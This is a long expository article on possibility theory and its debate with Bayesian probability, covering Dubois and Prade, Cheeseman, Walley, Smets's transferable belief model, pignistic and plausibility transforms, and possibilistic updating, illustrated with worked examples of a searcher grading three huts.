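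The order cannot rank two different probability distributions. Both sum to 1, so if one is lower at some state, it must be higher at another. A Bayesian who wants to call one of them less informative needs another measure, such as entropy.

The principle of minimal specificity uses the order to turn evidence into grades. Among the distributions that fit the evidence, it selects the one with the highest grades, which rules out no more than the evidence does. The warden's report of a light, believed to degree 0.6, meant that the necessity of "hut 1 or hut 2" had to be at least 0.6, which limited hut 3 to 0.4 and left the other two at 1. If the searcher also believes "hut 1 or hut 3" to degree 0.3, hut 2 can have at most 0.7, and the grades become 1, 0.7 and 0.4. Each report of this kind caps the grades of the states outside it, and each state gets the lowest cap that applies to it. The method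 works as long as at least one state has no cap.

Maximum entropy has a similar aim, but a report can have no effect on its result. The flat probability distribution already gives "hut 1 or hut 2" a probability of 2/3, which meets the required minimum of 0.6. The maximum-entropy distribution is therefore still 1/3 for each hut, as it was before the warden reported the light. Dubois makes the same complaint using the example of someone who believes to degree 0.4 that a coin will land heads and to degree 0.1 that it will land tails. Maximum entropy still gives 1/2 to each.

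A stronger report changes the result of both methods. If the searcher believes "hut 1 or hut 2" to degree 0.9, maximum entropy gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and minimal specificity gives possibilities of 1, 1 and 0.1. Dubois and Prade point out that the maximum-entropy distribution for a report like this is always among those the possibility distribution allows. They consider it a good basis for a decision, but not a description of what the agent knows.

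### Belief without a bet

*Representing partial ignorance* (Dubois, Prade and Smets, 1996) argues for this separation of knowledge from decisions. They describe a major Bayesian argument that people represent uncertainty only to make decisions, and so should represent it as a probability distribution, which is what decisions need. They reject the premise because people also revise their beliefs when new information arrives, and can do so with no decision in view. An agent can therefore reason with a different representation and still make Bayesian decisions, by converting it into betting probabilities only when there is a bet to make.

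Reasoning with rules that have exceptions is one such task. Benferhat, Bonnefon and da Silva Neves, in *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies*, interpret "generally, birds fly" to mean that a bird that flies is more plausible than a bird that does not. We can satisfy both this rule and the rule that penguins do not fly by giving grade 1 to flying birds other than penguins, 0.5 to birds of any kind that do not fly, and 0.2 to flying penguins. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that it flies, but we reverse that conclusion if we are then told that it is a penguin. This reasoning involves no stakes or prices. But the example does not favour possibility over probability, since flying can also be highly probable for a bird and highly improbable for a penguin, as Dubois and Prade grant in their 1994 paper.

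The separation can change the conclusion, as in a murder case that Dubois discusses. The suspects are Peter, Paul and Mary, and we know that a coin toss decided whether the killer would be a man or a woman. This evidence puts weight 1/2 on the set {Peter, Paul} and 1/2 on {Mary}. These weights define a belief function but not a possibility distribution, because the sets are not nested. Then we learn that Peter has an alibi. If we revise the belief function, the weight on the two men passes to Paul, and Paul and Mary are equally suspect. If we had first converted the weights into probabilities of 1/4 for each man and 1/2 for Mary, and then conditioned on the alibi, Mary would have probability 2/3.

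Dubois finds the figure of 2/3 very debatable because it depends on how many men were on the original list. With nine men, eight of whom then produced alibis, Mary's probability would be 9/10. A Bayesian can reply that it should depend on the number of men, because if the man was picked at random, each alibi makes it less likely that the killer was a man. But we do not know how the man was chosen. If Paul was the only man who would have taken the job, 1/2 is correct, and if Peter was, Mary is certainly guilty. Across all such cases, Paul's probability of guilt ranges from 0 to 1/2. The revised belief function gives him the highest value in this range, so its answer is no more neutral than the Bayesian one.

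### Cheeseman's defence of probability

In his paper, Cheeseman calls the rival theories "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". He holds that a distinction between kinds of uncertainty is worth making only if it affects predictions or decisions. His example, a black box that prints decimal digits, works like the unknown coin and the tested coin. Before seeing any digits, an observer gives a 7 probability 0.1. After 10,000 digits, with each of the ten equally common, the probability is still 0.1, but its standard deviation has fallen from a large value to about 0.003. Someone who has to bet immediately needs only the 0.1, but someone who could collect more digits also needs the standard deviation.

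In the 1988 reply, Dubois and Prade make the same comparison with coins, and say that only ignorance has much hope of being reduced by more evidence. The two sides therefore agree about why the difference matters, but not about whether a probability distribution over the coin's bias represents it well enough.

Cheeseman answers the objection about changes of scale by saying that the details of a real problem determine which scale to use. If we know only that a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, equal areas should have equal probabilities, so a latitude where the ocean is wide is more probable than one where it is narrow. Suppose we then hear that the ship has orders to sail to a particular latitude, but interference keeps us from hearing which one. Once the ship has had time to arrive, all latitudes should be equally probable. The distribution has changed because we have learned something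 about how the ship came to be where it is.

Dubois and Prade are concerned with people who lack this kind of background. For example, someone who knows nothing about a horse race might give probability 1/2 to "horse 4 will win" and, when asked separately, 1/2 to "an even-numbered horse will win". Together, these answers imply that every other even-numbered horse has probability 0 of winning. Cheeseman would tell this person to find out how many horses are running, and he writes that no theory can yield anything useful about an undefined problem. Dubois and Prade reply that human experts routinely cope with partly undefined problems and often cannot list every alternative in advance.

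Cheeseman's most ambitious argument relies on a theorem of the physicist Richard Cox, published in 1946. Cox considered any measure that gives a real number to the credibility of one proposition in the light of another, subject to two main conditions:

1. The credibility of "b and c" given a depends only on the credibility of b given a and the credibility of c given both a and b.
2. The credibility of "not b" is a function of the credibility of b.

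With some further assumptions about smoothness, every such measure is a probability measure, possibly on a different scale. Cheeseman concludes that a theory breaking the laws of probability must break some basic requirement of reason.

Dubois and Prade accept Cox's condition on "and" but not his condition on "not". If b has possibility 1, "not b" can have any possibility from 0 to 1, so the possibility of "not b" is not a function of the possibility of b. Assuming that it is a function means assuming that a single number can describe both belief and disbelief, which is the point in dispute. Their reply shows that Cox's theorem does not prove that only probability is rational, but it does not answer Cheeseman's demand for a practical difference.

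### What a grade of 0.7 means

Suppose hut 3 has a possibility grade of 0.7. Bayesians have long been able to explain a probability of 0.7 as a betting price, but Dubois, Prade and Smets conceded in 2001 that possibility theory had no comparable set of definitions. There are now at least three candidate definitions of a possibility grade.

Robin Giles proposed in 1982 that a grade is an upper probability, and Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, favours this reading. Hut 3's grade then means that the searcher would sell a €1 ticket on hut 3 for €0.70 or more. This meaning is clear, but it does not explain the maximum rule. If two logically independent propositions A and B each have an upper probability of 1/2, the rule gives "A or B" an upper probability of 1/2 as well, but Walley notes that any value from 1/2 to 1 would be consistent.

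Dubois and colleagues keep the ordinary Bayesian bets, in which the buying and selling prices are equal, but deny that one can infer a person's whole state of belief from these prices. Many states of belief lead to the same prices, and the least committed of them is a possibility distribution. A possibility grade of 0.7 is therefore a cautious inference from someone's betting rates. The caution may be misplaced. A person who knows that the draw was fair and one who knows nothing will both quote 1/3 for each hut, and under this method both are represented as ignorant.

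The third reading is likelihood. In their reply to Cheeseman, Dubois and Prade derive it for the statement "Mary is young". Suppose that 70% of speakers would call a 30-year-old young, and write g for a degree of possibility and * for the operation that combines two degrees. By Cox's condition on "and", the possibility that Mary is young and 30 can be worked out in two ways:

g(young given 30) * g(30) = g(30 given young) * g(young).

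If we know nothing about Mary's age beforehand, g(30) and g(young) are both 1, and combining a degree with 1 leaves it unchanged. Therefore g(30 given young) = g(young given 30) = 0.7. For the searcher, a grade of 0.7 for hut 3 would mean that the readings are 0.7 times as probable if the walker is there as if the walker is in the best-supported hut. The maximum rule also makes some sense under this interpretation, because the probability of the readings given "hut 2 or hut 3" is an average of the two likelihoods with unknown weights, and this average can be at most the larger likelihood.

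These readings are not interchangeable, because grades that correctly describe relative likelihoods can lead to overconfident bets if they are also treated as upper probabilities. On the likelihood reading, one warm patch over hut 1 gives the grades 1, 0.375 and 0.375, so hut 1 has necessity 0.625. If the grades were also upper probabilities, the searcher should be willing to pay up to €0.625 for a €1 ticket on hut 1. A Bayesian with a flat prior values that ticket at about €0.57. A Bayesian who started with probability 0.1 for hut 1 and 0.45 for each of the others values it at about €0.23, and someone who allows every prior has no reason to pay anything.

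### The price of the maximum rule

Walley compared Bayesian probabilities, belief functions, possibility measures and his preferred theory of upper and lower expected values on six criteria: a clear interpretation, the ability to represent imprecision, justified rules for calculation, consistency, ease of assessment and ease of computation. He rated Bayesian probability highly for interpretation, rules and consistency, but poorly for imprecision and assessment. Possibility measures can represent complete ignorance and vague statements, and they are simple to specify because they need only one grade per state. But Walley found no compelling justification for the rules that combine them.

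Walley also found that possibility measures cannot represent many ordinary judgements. One example is the judgement that a football team is no more likely to win than not, but more likely to win than draw, and more likely to draw than lose. In another example, two independent witnesses report different events, each with credibility 1/2. Three ways of modelling their independence all give 1/4 as the lower probability that both events happened. Possibility theory gives 1/2, the same as for either event alone, because the necessity of "A and B" is always the smaller of the two necessities. Walley concluded that possibility measures are useful for some problems but inadequate as a general theory, and he reached the same conclusion about Bayesian probabilities and belief functions.

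The corresponding weakness for "or" is that the possibilities of weakly supported states never add up. Suppose there are 100 huts, and hut 1 is ten times as probable as each of the others. Hut 1 then has probability 10/109, or about 0.09, so the walker is very probably somewhere else. If the searcher grades each hut by its probability relative to the most probable one, hut 1 gets possibility 1 and the others get 0.1 each. "Somewhere else" then also has possibility 0.1, so hut 1 has necessity 0.9.

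Treating the grades as upper probabilities corrects the error, but the limitation remains. The other 99 huts together have probability 0.91, so at least one of them must have a grade of 0.91 or more, and since the evidence doesn't distinguish between them, they all must. The necessity of hut 1 falls to 0.09, as it should. But "somewhere else" still has necessity 0, because hut 1 has grade 1. A possibility distribution cannot represent hut 1 as the most plausible single hut and also support the belief that the walker is not there.

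This follows from the same feature that keeps a representation of ignorance unchanged when the list of states changes. *Subjective foundation of possibility theory* (Giang, 2016) restates conditions from Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow's work on choice under complete ignorance in the early 1950s. Two of these conditions express ignorance. Relabelling the states should not change the value of an option, and neither should deleting a state that duplicates the outcome of another. No probability distribution satisfies both. But the conditions also mean that a ticket that wins if the walker is in any of 99 huts must have the same value as one that wins only if the walker is in the hundredth, because deleting duplicates leaves each ticket with one winning state and one losing state.

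Almost anyone would prefer the ticket on 99 huts. Dubois and colleagues can agree, since they convert the possibility distribution to probabilities before betting, but this makes the bet depend on the list of states again. The number of states looks like evidence when they are 100 real huts, and ignoring it is then a serious loss, but it is not evidence when they are 100 ways of dividing up "life on other planets". An ignorant agent may not know which case applies.

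### Human judgements

Psychologists have also asked whether people's judgements follow possibility theory. Many earlier studies had found that probability theory fits these judgements poorly, and *Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty* (Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné, 2003) reports four experiments on whether possibility theory fits better. In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste tested how people reason with rules that have exceptions. They argue that classical logic and probability theory are standards for a special case, and that everyday reasoning usually starts from imperfect knowledge.

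If people's judgments fit probability theory poorly, that does not in itself support possibility theory. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, which violates both theories. A holds in every state where "A and B" holds, so neither the sum of the states' probabilities nor the maximum of their possibilities can be larger for "A and B". Departures from probability theory may also be more limited than they look. *Surprising Rationality* tests two models that predict judgments will agree with probability theory for some combinations of events and be systematically biased for others.

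Judgements about "or" statements distinguish the two theories more directly. As people learn of more huts where the walker might be, each with only weak support, their confidence that the walker is in one of them should keep rising under probability theory but stay at the level of the best-supported hut under possibility theory.

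## Turning possibilities into betting probabilities

A searcher with possibility grades of 1, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three huts still has to decide where to walk first. Philippe Smets, of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, developed the separation of beliefs from bets into a full theory, the transferable belief model. *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) describes its two levels. At the credal level (from the Latin *credo*, "I believe"), an agent holds and revises beliefs using belief functions. At the pignistic level (from *pignus*, a wager), the agent converts those beliefs into probabilities and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The model covers possibility distributions as a special case.

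In one of Smets's examples, a witness who is reliable with probability 0.7 testifies that a killer is a man. A Bayesian who starts with a probability of 1/2 for each sex computes (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85. In Smets's model, a weight of 0.7 goes to "man" and 0.3 stays on the set of both sexes, so the belief that the killer is a man is 0.7. Smets holds that the extra 0.15 would be relevant only if someone had picked the killer at random from a population that was half male. If Phil and Tom are the only male suspects and Phil turns out to be innocent, the whole 0.7 transfers to Tom, and the model is named after this transfer.

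### The pignistic transform

To bet, the agent divides each set's weight equally among its members:

BetP(s) = the sum of m(A) / |A| over the sets A that contain s,

where m(A) is the weight on A and |A| is the number of states in it. For the witness, half of the uncommitted 0.3 goes to each sex, and the probability for betting on a man is 0.85. Smets and the Bayesian therefore disagree about the belief but would accept the same bet.

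For a possibility distribution, number the states so that the grades fall from π₁ = 1 down to πₙ, and set πₙ₊₁ = 0. The weighted sets are then the first state, the first two states, and so on, and the first j states have weight πⱼ − πⱼ₊₁. Equal sharing gives

p(sᵢ) = the sum of (πⱼ − πⱼ₊₁) / j for j from i to n.

With the searcher's grades, the probabilities are:

- Hut 3: 0.7/3 = 0.233
- Hut 2: 0.1/2 + 0.7/3 = 0.283
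- Hut 1: 0.2/1 + 0.1/2 + 0.7/3 = 0.483

Lawry and colleagues, whose simulated agents choose what to sample with these probabilities, call the result arguably the least biased distribution that the grades allow. Dubois and colleagues describe it as the centre of gravity of all the distributions the grades allow. We can check this for three huts by taking them in each of the six possible orders. Each time, we give the first hut as much probability as the grades allow, give the second as much of the rest as they allow, and leave the remainder to the third. For example, the order 3, 2, 1 gives 0.7 to hut 3, 0.1 to hut 2 and 0.2 to hut 1. The average over the six orders is again 0.483 for hut 1, 0.283 for hut 2 and 0.233 for hut 3.

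### The premise behind equal shares

Smets (2013), in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, first published in 1990, derives the transform from requirements on bets. The derivation covers many kinds of belief measure, but for belief functions the argument can be put briefly:

1. The agent's betting probabilities depend only on the agent's beliefs.
2. If a random device selects one of two situations, the first with probability α, the betting probabilities for the combined situation are α times those for the first plus 1 − α times those for the second.
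3. A belief function is equivalent to a device that selects a set according to the weights and tells the agent only that the truth lies in that set.
4. Within a set, swapping the names of the states changes nothing, so they have equal probability. States outside the set have probability 0.
5. The agent should therefore divide each set's weight equally among its members.

The argument depends mainly on step 2, which requires a property called linearity. Mixing two states of belief and then converting the result should give the same probabilities as converting each state and then mixing. This is compelling when a real random device does the mixing. If a fair coin decides whether Mary or one of two men commits a murder, the betting probability for Mary should be 1/2, whatever we think about the men. Smets (2005) argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must accept linearity.

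Some people do not accept equal sharing when they lack information. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) explains that Smets's theory requires them to value an option whose outcome could be anything in a set at the average utility of the outcomes in that set. In Ellsberg's urn, 30 balls are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion, so the belief function puts weight 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the set {black, yellow}. Sharing the 2/3 equally gives each colour probability 1/3, which loses the belief function's distinction between the known proportion of red and the unknown proportion of black. A bettor who follows Smets is therefore indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, while most people prefer red.

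### From bets back to grades

Suppose we know only the searcher's betting probabilities and want to recover the grades. The pignistic transform has an inverse for possibility distributions:

π(s) = the sum, over all states t, of the smaller of p(s) and p(t).

For hut 2, this gives 0.283 + 0.283 + 0.233 = 0.8. For hut 3, every term is 0.233 and the sum is 0.7. For the most probable hut, the terms are the three probabilities, which sum to 1.

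Different belief functions can lead to the same bets, although different possibility distributions never do. In 2001, Dubois and colleagues proved that the least committed belief function leading to a given set of bets is the possibility distribution produced by the inverse transformation. This is why uniform bets map back to total ignorance.

The proof starts with the set of all n states. Any weight on this set adds 1/n of itself to every state's betting probability, so the weight can be at most n times the smallest betting probability. The possibility distribution gives the full set exactly this maximum weight. The same reasoning applies after removing the least probable state, and again after each further removal. Among belief functions with the same betting probabilities, the possibility distribution also has the largest average set size, where each set counts in proportion to its weight.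 This average is 2.5 huts for the grades 1, 0.8 and 0.7, but only 1 for a belief function that assigns the same betting probabilities directly to single huts.

However, "least committed" has more than one meaning for belief functions, and the theorem does not hold for all of them. Suppose the bets are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The inverse gives possibility grades of 1, 0.75 and 0.75, so the necessity of hut 1 is 0.25. But a weight of 1/2 on {s₁, s₂} and 1/2 on {s₁, s₃} gives the same bets with a belief of 0 in hut 1. If commitment is measured by the degree of belief in each proposition, the possibility distribution commits the searcher to more about hut 1. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the other orderings they consider do not pick out a unique least informed belief function.

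They also limit the inverse to betting probabilities. If the probabilities are well-established frequencies, caution about what lies behind them serves no purpose, so they recommend the most informative possibility distribution that still allows those probabilities. Probabilities of 0.483, 0.283 and 0.233 then give grades of about 1, 0.517 and 0.233 instead of 1, 0.8 and 0.7.

### Evidence before or after the conversion

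Suppose a ranger reaches hut 1 and finds it empty. The searcher can update the grades and then convert them to probabilities, or convert them first and then update the probabilities.

| Step | Hut 2 | Hut 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grades without hut 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Divided by the larger grade | 1 | 0.875 |
| Betting probabilities if the searcher updates first | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
| Betting probabilities if the searcher converts first | 0.548 | 0.452 |

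The weight of 0.1 on "hut 1 or hut 2" helps explain the difference. If the searcher updates first, all of it passes to hut 2. If the searcher converts first, half of it has already gone to hut 1 and is lost when the ranger rules that hut out. Smets recommends updating at the credal level, which means going back to the grades each time and discarding the old betting probabilities.

This has a cost when one bet follows another. Before the ranger arrives, an opponent buys two tickets from the searcher at prices that the searcher considers fair:

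- €496 if the walker is in hut 2, for €272, with the price refunded if the walker is in hut 1
- €7 if the walker is in hut 1, for €3.38

If the walker is in hut 1, the searcher refunds the €272, pays €7 and is €3.62 worse off. If hut 1 is empty, the searcher now values the first ticket at 0.5625 × €496 = €279 and buys it back at that price. The searcher loses €7 on that ticket but keeps the €3.38 from the other, so the total loss is again €3.62.

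Like the Dutch book for conditioning, this trap works only if the opponent knows the searcher's updating rule in advance, which Smets's model fixes. However, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty* (Smets, 2005), an annotated list of publications, includes a 1993 paper arguing that nobody can build a Dutch book against the model. One possible defence is to evaluate the trades together. A searcher who foresees the repurchase can see that the package loses €3.62 wherever the walker is, and would reject it under any probability distribution. But the searcher then has to consider likely future bets when pricing the current one.

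Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, think this undermines the separation of the two levels. Decisions create new uncertainties and change existing ones, so in practice an agent alternates between inferring and deciding. They discuss an example from Delmotte and Smets in which changing the order reverses the conclusion. Thirty sensors report whether a target is a friend or a foe. A working sensor is always right, and nobody knows how a broken one behaves. Eleven high-quality sensors each work with probability 0.99, and nineteen lower-quality sensors each work with probability 0.9. Ten high-quality sensors and one lower-quality sensor indicate a friend, while one high-quality sensor and eighteen lower-quality sensors indicate a foe.

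Dempster's rule is the standard way to combine belief functions from independent sources. It intersects each set from one source with each set from the other and gives each intersection the product of the two sets' weights. It then discards any weight on empty intersections and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Combining the thirty reports with this rule makes a friend about ten times as probable as a foe. Converting each report into pignistic probabilities first and then multiplying them instead makes a foe about eleven times as probable as a friend.

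The odds for a single sensor explain the reversal. Equal sharing turns a high-quality report into probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005, or odds of 199 to 1, and any other report into odds of 19 to 1. A Bayesian would get these odds by assuming that broken sensors give either reading at random. The combined belief functions correspond to odds of 100 to 1 and 10 to 1, which a Bayesian would get by assuming that each broken sensor was stuck on the reading it gave. Both orders of calculation involve an assumption about broken sensors, and the answer in this example depends on which assumption is made.

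### The betting frame

Equal sharing brings back the principle of indifference, so the betting probabilities again depend on how we list the states. Suppose the searcher divides hut 3 into a ground floor and an attic, each with grade 0.7. Hut 3 as a whole still has possibility 0.7 and necessity 0, but the betting probabilities become 0.425 for hut 1, 0.225 for hut 2 and 0.35 for hut 3. Hut 3 now has a higher betting probability than hut 2, although its grade is lower. Dividing hut 3 into more and more parts moves its betting probability towards its possibility, 0.7, and dividing hut 1 instead moves it towards its necessity, 0, so the choice of list can put it almost anywhere between the two.

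*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports Smets's reply that the agent must choose a betting frame, the list of alternatives on which people can place stakes, before computing the probabilities. Changing the frame changes the bets but not the beliefs, which is an improvement on a Bayesian who has to change a prior. But the searcher can safely use only one frame at a time. If the searcher used both, an opponent who noticed could buy a €1 ticket on hut 3 for €0.233 and sell it back for €0.35.

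The frame also has to list states of the world, not just possible payoffs. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* describes a case in which the pignistic criterion prefers an option that another option dominates. In a similar case with the huts, ticket A pays €100 in huts 1 and 2 and nothing in hut 3. Ticket B pays €100 in hut 1, €90 in hut 2 and nothing in hut 3, so it is never better than A. If a completely ignorant searcher averages over the distinct payoffs, A is worth €50 and B is worth €63.33. If the searcher averages over the huts instead, A is worth €66.67 and B is still worth €63.33, so A correctly ranks above B.

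On indifference itself, Smets is open about the result and calls it the "generalized insufficient reason principle". The defence is that equal sharing follows from coherent betting, and that it enters only when the agent bets, so it does not affect how the agent learns. Smets (2013), in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities*, first published in 1994, applies the model to repeated trials with an unknown chance of success, such as tosses of a coin of unknown bias. After r heads and t tails, under some further assumptions, the belief that the next toss will be heads is r/(r + t + 1), the belief in tails is t/(r + t + 1), and a weight of 1/(r + t + 1) remains uncommitted. Sharing that weight equally gives heads a betting probability of

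(r + 1/2) / (r + t + 1),

which is exactly the Bayesian prediction from Jeffreys's prior. After ten heads in a row, both give 0.955. The belief in heads is 0.909, and the uncommitted weight of 0.091 shows how much the tosses have left open. In this case, the two-level agent bets like a Bayesian with one particular prior, so anyone who objects to that prior has the same reason to object to the bets.

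### The plausibility transform

Cobb and Shenoy prefer the plausibility transform, which Voorbraak had proposed in 1989. It divides each state's possibility by the sum of all the states' possibilities. For a belief function, it uses each state's plausibility instead, which is the total weight of the sets containing that state. The grades 1, 0.8 and 0.7 become probabilities of 0.4, 0.32 and 0.28. If the ranger rules out hut 1, huts 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.533 and 0.467, whether the searcher converts the grades to probabilities before or after updating.

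This holds for any evidence that the agent combines by Dempster's rule. An intersection contains a state only if both sets contain it, so each state's combined plausibility is the product of its two earlier plausibilities, up to a constant shared by all states. Converting to probabilities first, then multiplying and rescaling, gives the same result as combining first and converting afterward. With the thirty sensors, both orders make a friend ten times as probable as a foe.

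Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, describes two families of transforms. The first, which includes the pignistic transform, commutes with mixing. The second, which includes the plausibility transform, has corresponding properties for Dempster's rule. No transform can have both properties and also meet Smets's other requirements, because only the pignistic transform satisfies those requirements and linearity.

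The right transform for the searcher depends on what the grades mean. One warm reading over hut 1 gave relative likelihoods of 1, 0.375 and 0.375. The plausibility transform turns these into a probability of 4/7 for hut 1, the same as Bayes' rule with a flat prior, while the pignistic transform gives 0.75. If there are 100 huts, with a grade of 1 for hut 1 and 0.1 for each of the others, the plausibility transform gives hut 1 a probability of 0.09 and the pignistic transform gives 0.90. If the grades are relative likelihoods, the plausibility transform avoids the overconfidence of the pignistic one. It still assumes indifference between the huts, because rescaling a likelihood to sum to 1 amounts to assuming a flat prior. The plausibility transform's results also depend on the frame. Dividing hut 3 into two floors raises its probability from 0.28 to 0.44, a larger change than under the pignistic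 transform.

If the weights are known chances, the plausibility transform can contradict them. In the murder case with Peter, Paul and Mary, a fair coin gives Mary a probability of 1/2, but all three suspects have plausibility 1/2, so the transform gives each of them 1/3. Cobb and Shenoy concede that an opponent could exploit repeated bets on Mary at these odds. They reply that the pignistic transform has the same weakness, since a bettor using its odds of 2 to 1 for Mary against Peter would lose if the godfather always chose Peter over Paul. But the plausibility transform's error is more serious, because it contradicts the evidence about Mary, while the bettor had no evidence about how the godfather chooses between the men.

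Smets offered a more extreme counterexample with 70 hypotheses. The evidence puts weight 0.30 on the first, 0.01 on the second, and 0.69 on the set containing every hypothesis except the first. The pignistic transform gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.30 and the second 0.02. The plausibility transform makes the second more than twice as probable as the first, because 0.70 of the weight is compatible with it. Cobb and Shenoy defend this ranking by using Dempster's rule to combine the evidence with itself, as if many independent sources had reported it. After 500 such reports, the second hypothesis is almost certain. This is a reason to expect the evidence to favor the second hypothesis eventually, if independent reports like the first keep arriving. But someone who used the plausibility transform to bet after one report would give the first hypothesis a probability of only 0.006,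 although the evidence supports it to degree 0.30.

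## Bayes' rule with a maximum in place of a sum

A searcher with possibility grades can learn from evidence without first converting the grades into probabilities. For data D, the searcher multiplies each state's grade by the probability that the state gives to D, then divides all the products by the largest one:

π(s given D) = π(s) × P(D given s) / M,

where M is the largest value of π(t) × P(D given t) over all states t.

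Bayes' rule for probabilities has the same numerator but divides by the sum of the products. Dividing by the largest product, called ratio normalisation, brings the top grade back to 1. Other rules in possibility theory take the minimum of two grades instead of their product, or restore the top grade by addition. The statistician Jeremie Houssineau and several collaborators argue that the product with ratio normalisation is the proper counterpart of Bayes' rule.

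### From likelihoods to an updating rule

If every prior grade is 1, the rule divides each state's likelihood by the largest likelihood of any state. In *A semantics for possibility theory based on likelihoods*, Dubois, Moral and Prade (1995) defended this use of likelihoods as an exact interpretation of possibility. Earlier work had often treated possibilities as approximations to the plausibilities of a belief function.

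Walley and Moral (1999), in *Upper probabilities based only on the likelihood function*, propose rules that turn a likelihood into upper and lower probabilities when there are finitely many states and no prior. Under their rules, data that are equally probable in every state leave the agent completely ignorant, and the resulting prices avoid sure loss. Denœux, in *Likelihood-based belief function*, derives relative likelihoods from three principles: the result should depend on the data only through the likelihood, it should give the ordinary Bayesian posterior when combined with a prior probability distribution, and it should commit the agent to no more than the first two principles require.

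*Parameter estimation with a class of outer probability measures* (Houssineau, 2018) presents a wider framework that uses probability for random events and possibility for fixed unknowns. In one example, someone picks a die from a box of differently loaded dice and throws it. Repeated throws of one die would show stable frequencies, so each die has a probability distribution over its faces. The person picked whichever die they liked, so possibility grades describe which die it was. To find the credibility of a six, we multiply each die's grade by its probability of a six and take the largest product. The likelihood is still an ordinary probability, and only the prior and the posterior are possibility distributions.

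### A coin with three possible biases

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and ten tosses give seven heads. If the probability of heads is θ, the observed sequence has probability θ^7 × (1 − θ)^3, which is 0.0000066, 0.00098 and 0.00168 for the three values of θ. To update on the tosses, an agent who starts with possibility 1 for each value divides these numbers by the largest, while a Bayesian who starts with probability 1/3 for each divides them by their sum.

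| Proposition | Probability | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Bias 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Bias 0.8 | 0.631 | 1 | 0.418 |
| Bias 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Bias 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.633 | 1 | 0.418 |
| Bias 0.5 or 0.8 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.996 |

The ratio between the values of any two single biases is the same in both models. A bias of 0.5 has 0.582 times the probability of 0.8, and also 0.582 times its possibility. This holds for any data if the prior ratios agree, because each rule divides the values of all states by a single number. The two agents therefore rank the biases in the same order after every toss, and neither identifies the best-supported bias sooner. Under this rule, they can differ only in their judgments of propositions that cover several states, their predictions and their choices.

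The difference over compound propositions grows when we split a state. Suppose that fair coins come from ten mints and the agents list "fair, from mint 1", "fair, from mint 2" and so on as separate hypotheses. With a flat probability prior over the twelve hypotheses, the probability of a fair coin after the same seven heads is 0.853 instead of 0.367. The possibility of a fair coin is still 0.582, because it is the maximum over the ten fair-coin hypotheses, each of which has grade 0.582.

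A Bayesian can keep the answer at 0.367 by dividing the original 1/3 among the ten mints. But if somebody drew the coin at random from a bag of twelve, ten of them fair, then 0.853 is correct. Houssineau's framework can handle that case, since it represents a known random draw with probabilities.

### Predictions and choices

The Bayesian predicts the next toss by averaging the biases, which gives heads a probability of 0.688. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) gives a possibilistic version, calculated as for the die. The upper probability of an outcome is the largest product of a bias's grade and the probability that bias gives the outcome. For heads this is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. For tails it is 0.582 × 0.5 = 0.291, and the lower probability of heads is one minus this, or 0.709.

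The range from 0.709 to 0.8 lies above the Bayesian's 0.688, which is odd for a method meant to be more cautious about ignorance. The gap is wider if the bias can be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent has seen a single head. The grade of each bias θ is then θ itself, so the upper probability of tails is the maximum of θ × (1 − θ), which is 0.25, and the lower probability of heads is 0.75. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3.

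A more cautious method considers every probability distribution over the biases that is consistent with the grades, and gives the range of their predictions. For the three-bias coin, the lowest prediction is 0.624, which comes from putting as much probability as possible on the lower biases. For the single head, the range is 0.5 to 1. Each range includes the corresponding Bayesian prediction. An agent who predicts from possibilities therefore has to choose a method of prediction as well as an updating rule.

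The value of a bet depends on a similar choice, that of the transform used to turn possibilities into probabilities. A ticket that pays €1 if the bias is 0.8 is worth €0.708 under the pignistic transform and €0.631 under the plausibility transform, which matches the Bayesian value.

### Two derivations of the rule

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif derive the rule in two ways. One treats updating as information processing, in which the agent should neither lose information nor invent it. It starts from a measure S(a) of the information that a grade a carries against a state, and makes four assumptions:

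1. A lower grade carries more information.
2. A grade of 1 carries none.
3. If independent sources give grades a and b, then S(ab) = S(a) + S(b).
4. S is continuous.

Only S(a) = −k log a, where the positive constant k sets the unit, meets these conditions. With k = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the ten tosses give 8 bits of evidence against a bias of 0.2, whose relative likelihood is 1/256. They give 0.78 bits against 0.5 and none against 0.8.

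The input at each state is the information in its prior grade plus the information in its relative likelihood. The output is the information in its posterior grade plus the information in M, which is the same number for every state. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, interpret M as the consistency of the prior with the likelihood. Setting input equal to output at every state gives

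log π(s given D) = log π(s) + log L(s) − log M,

where L(s) is the relative likelihood. This is the updating rule in logarithms, and because the top posterior grade must be 1, M has to be the largest product.

With the flat prior, M is 1. An agent who graded the fair coin 0.7 after the tosses would lose about 0.27 bits of the evidence against it, and one who graded it 0.4 would invent about 0.54 bits. A rule can do both at once by grading some states too high and others too low.

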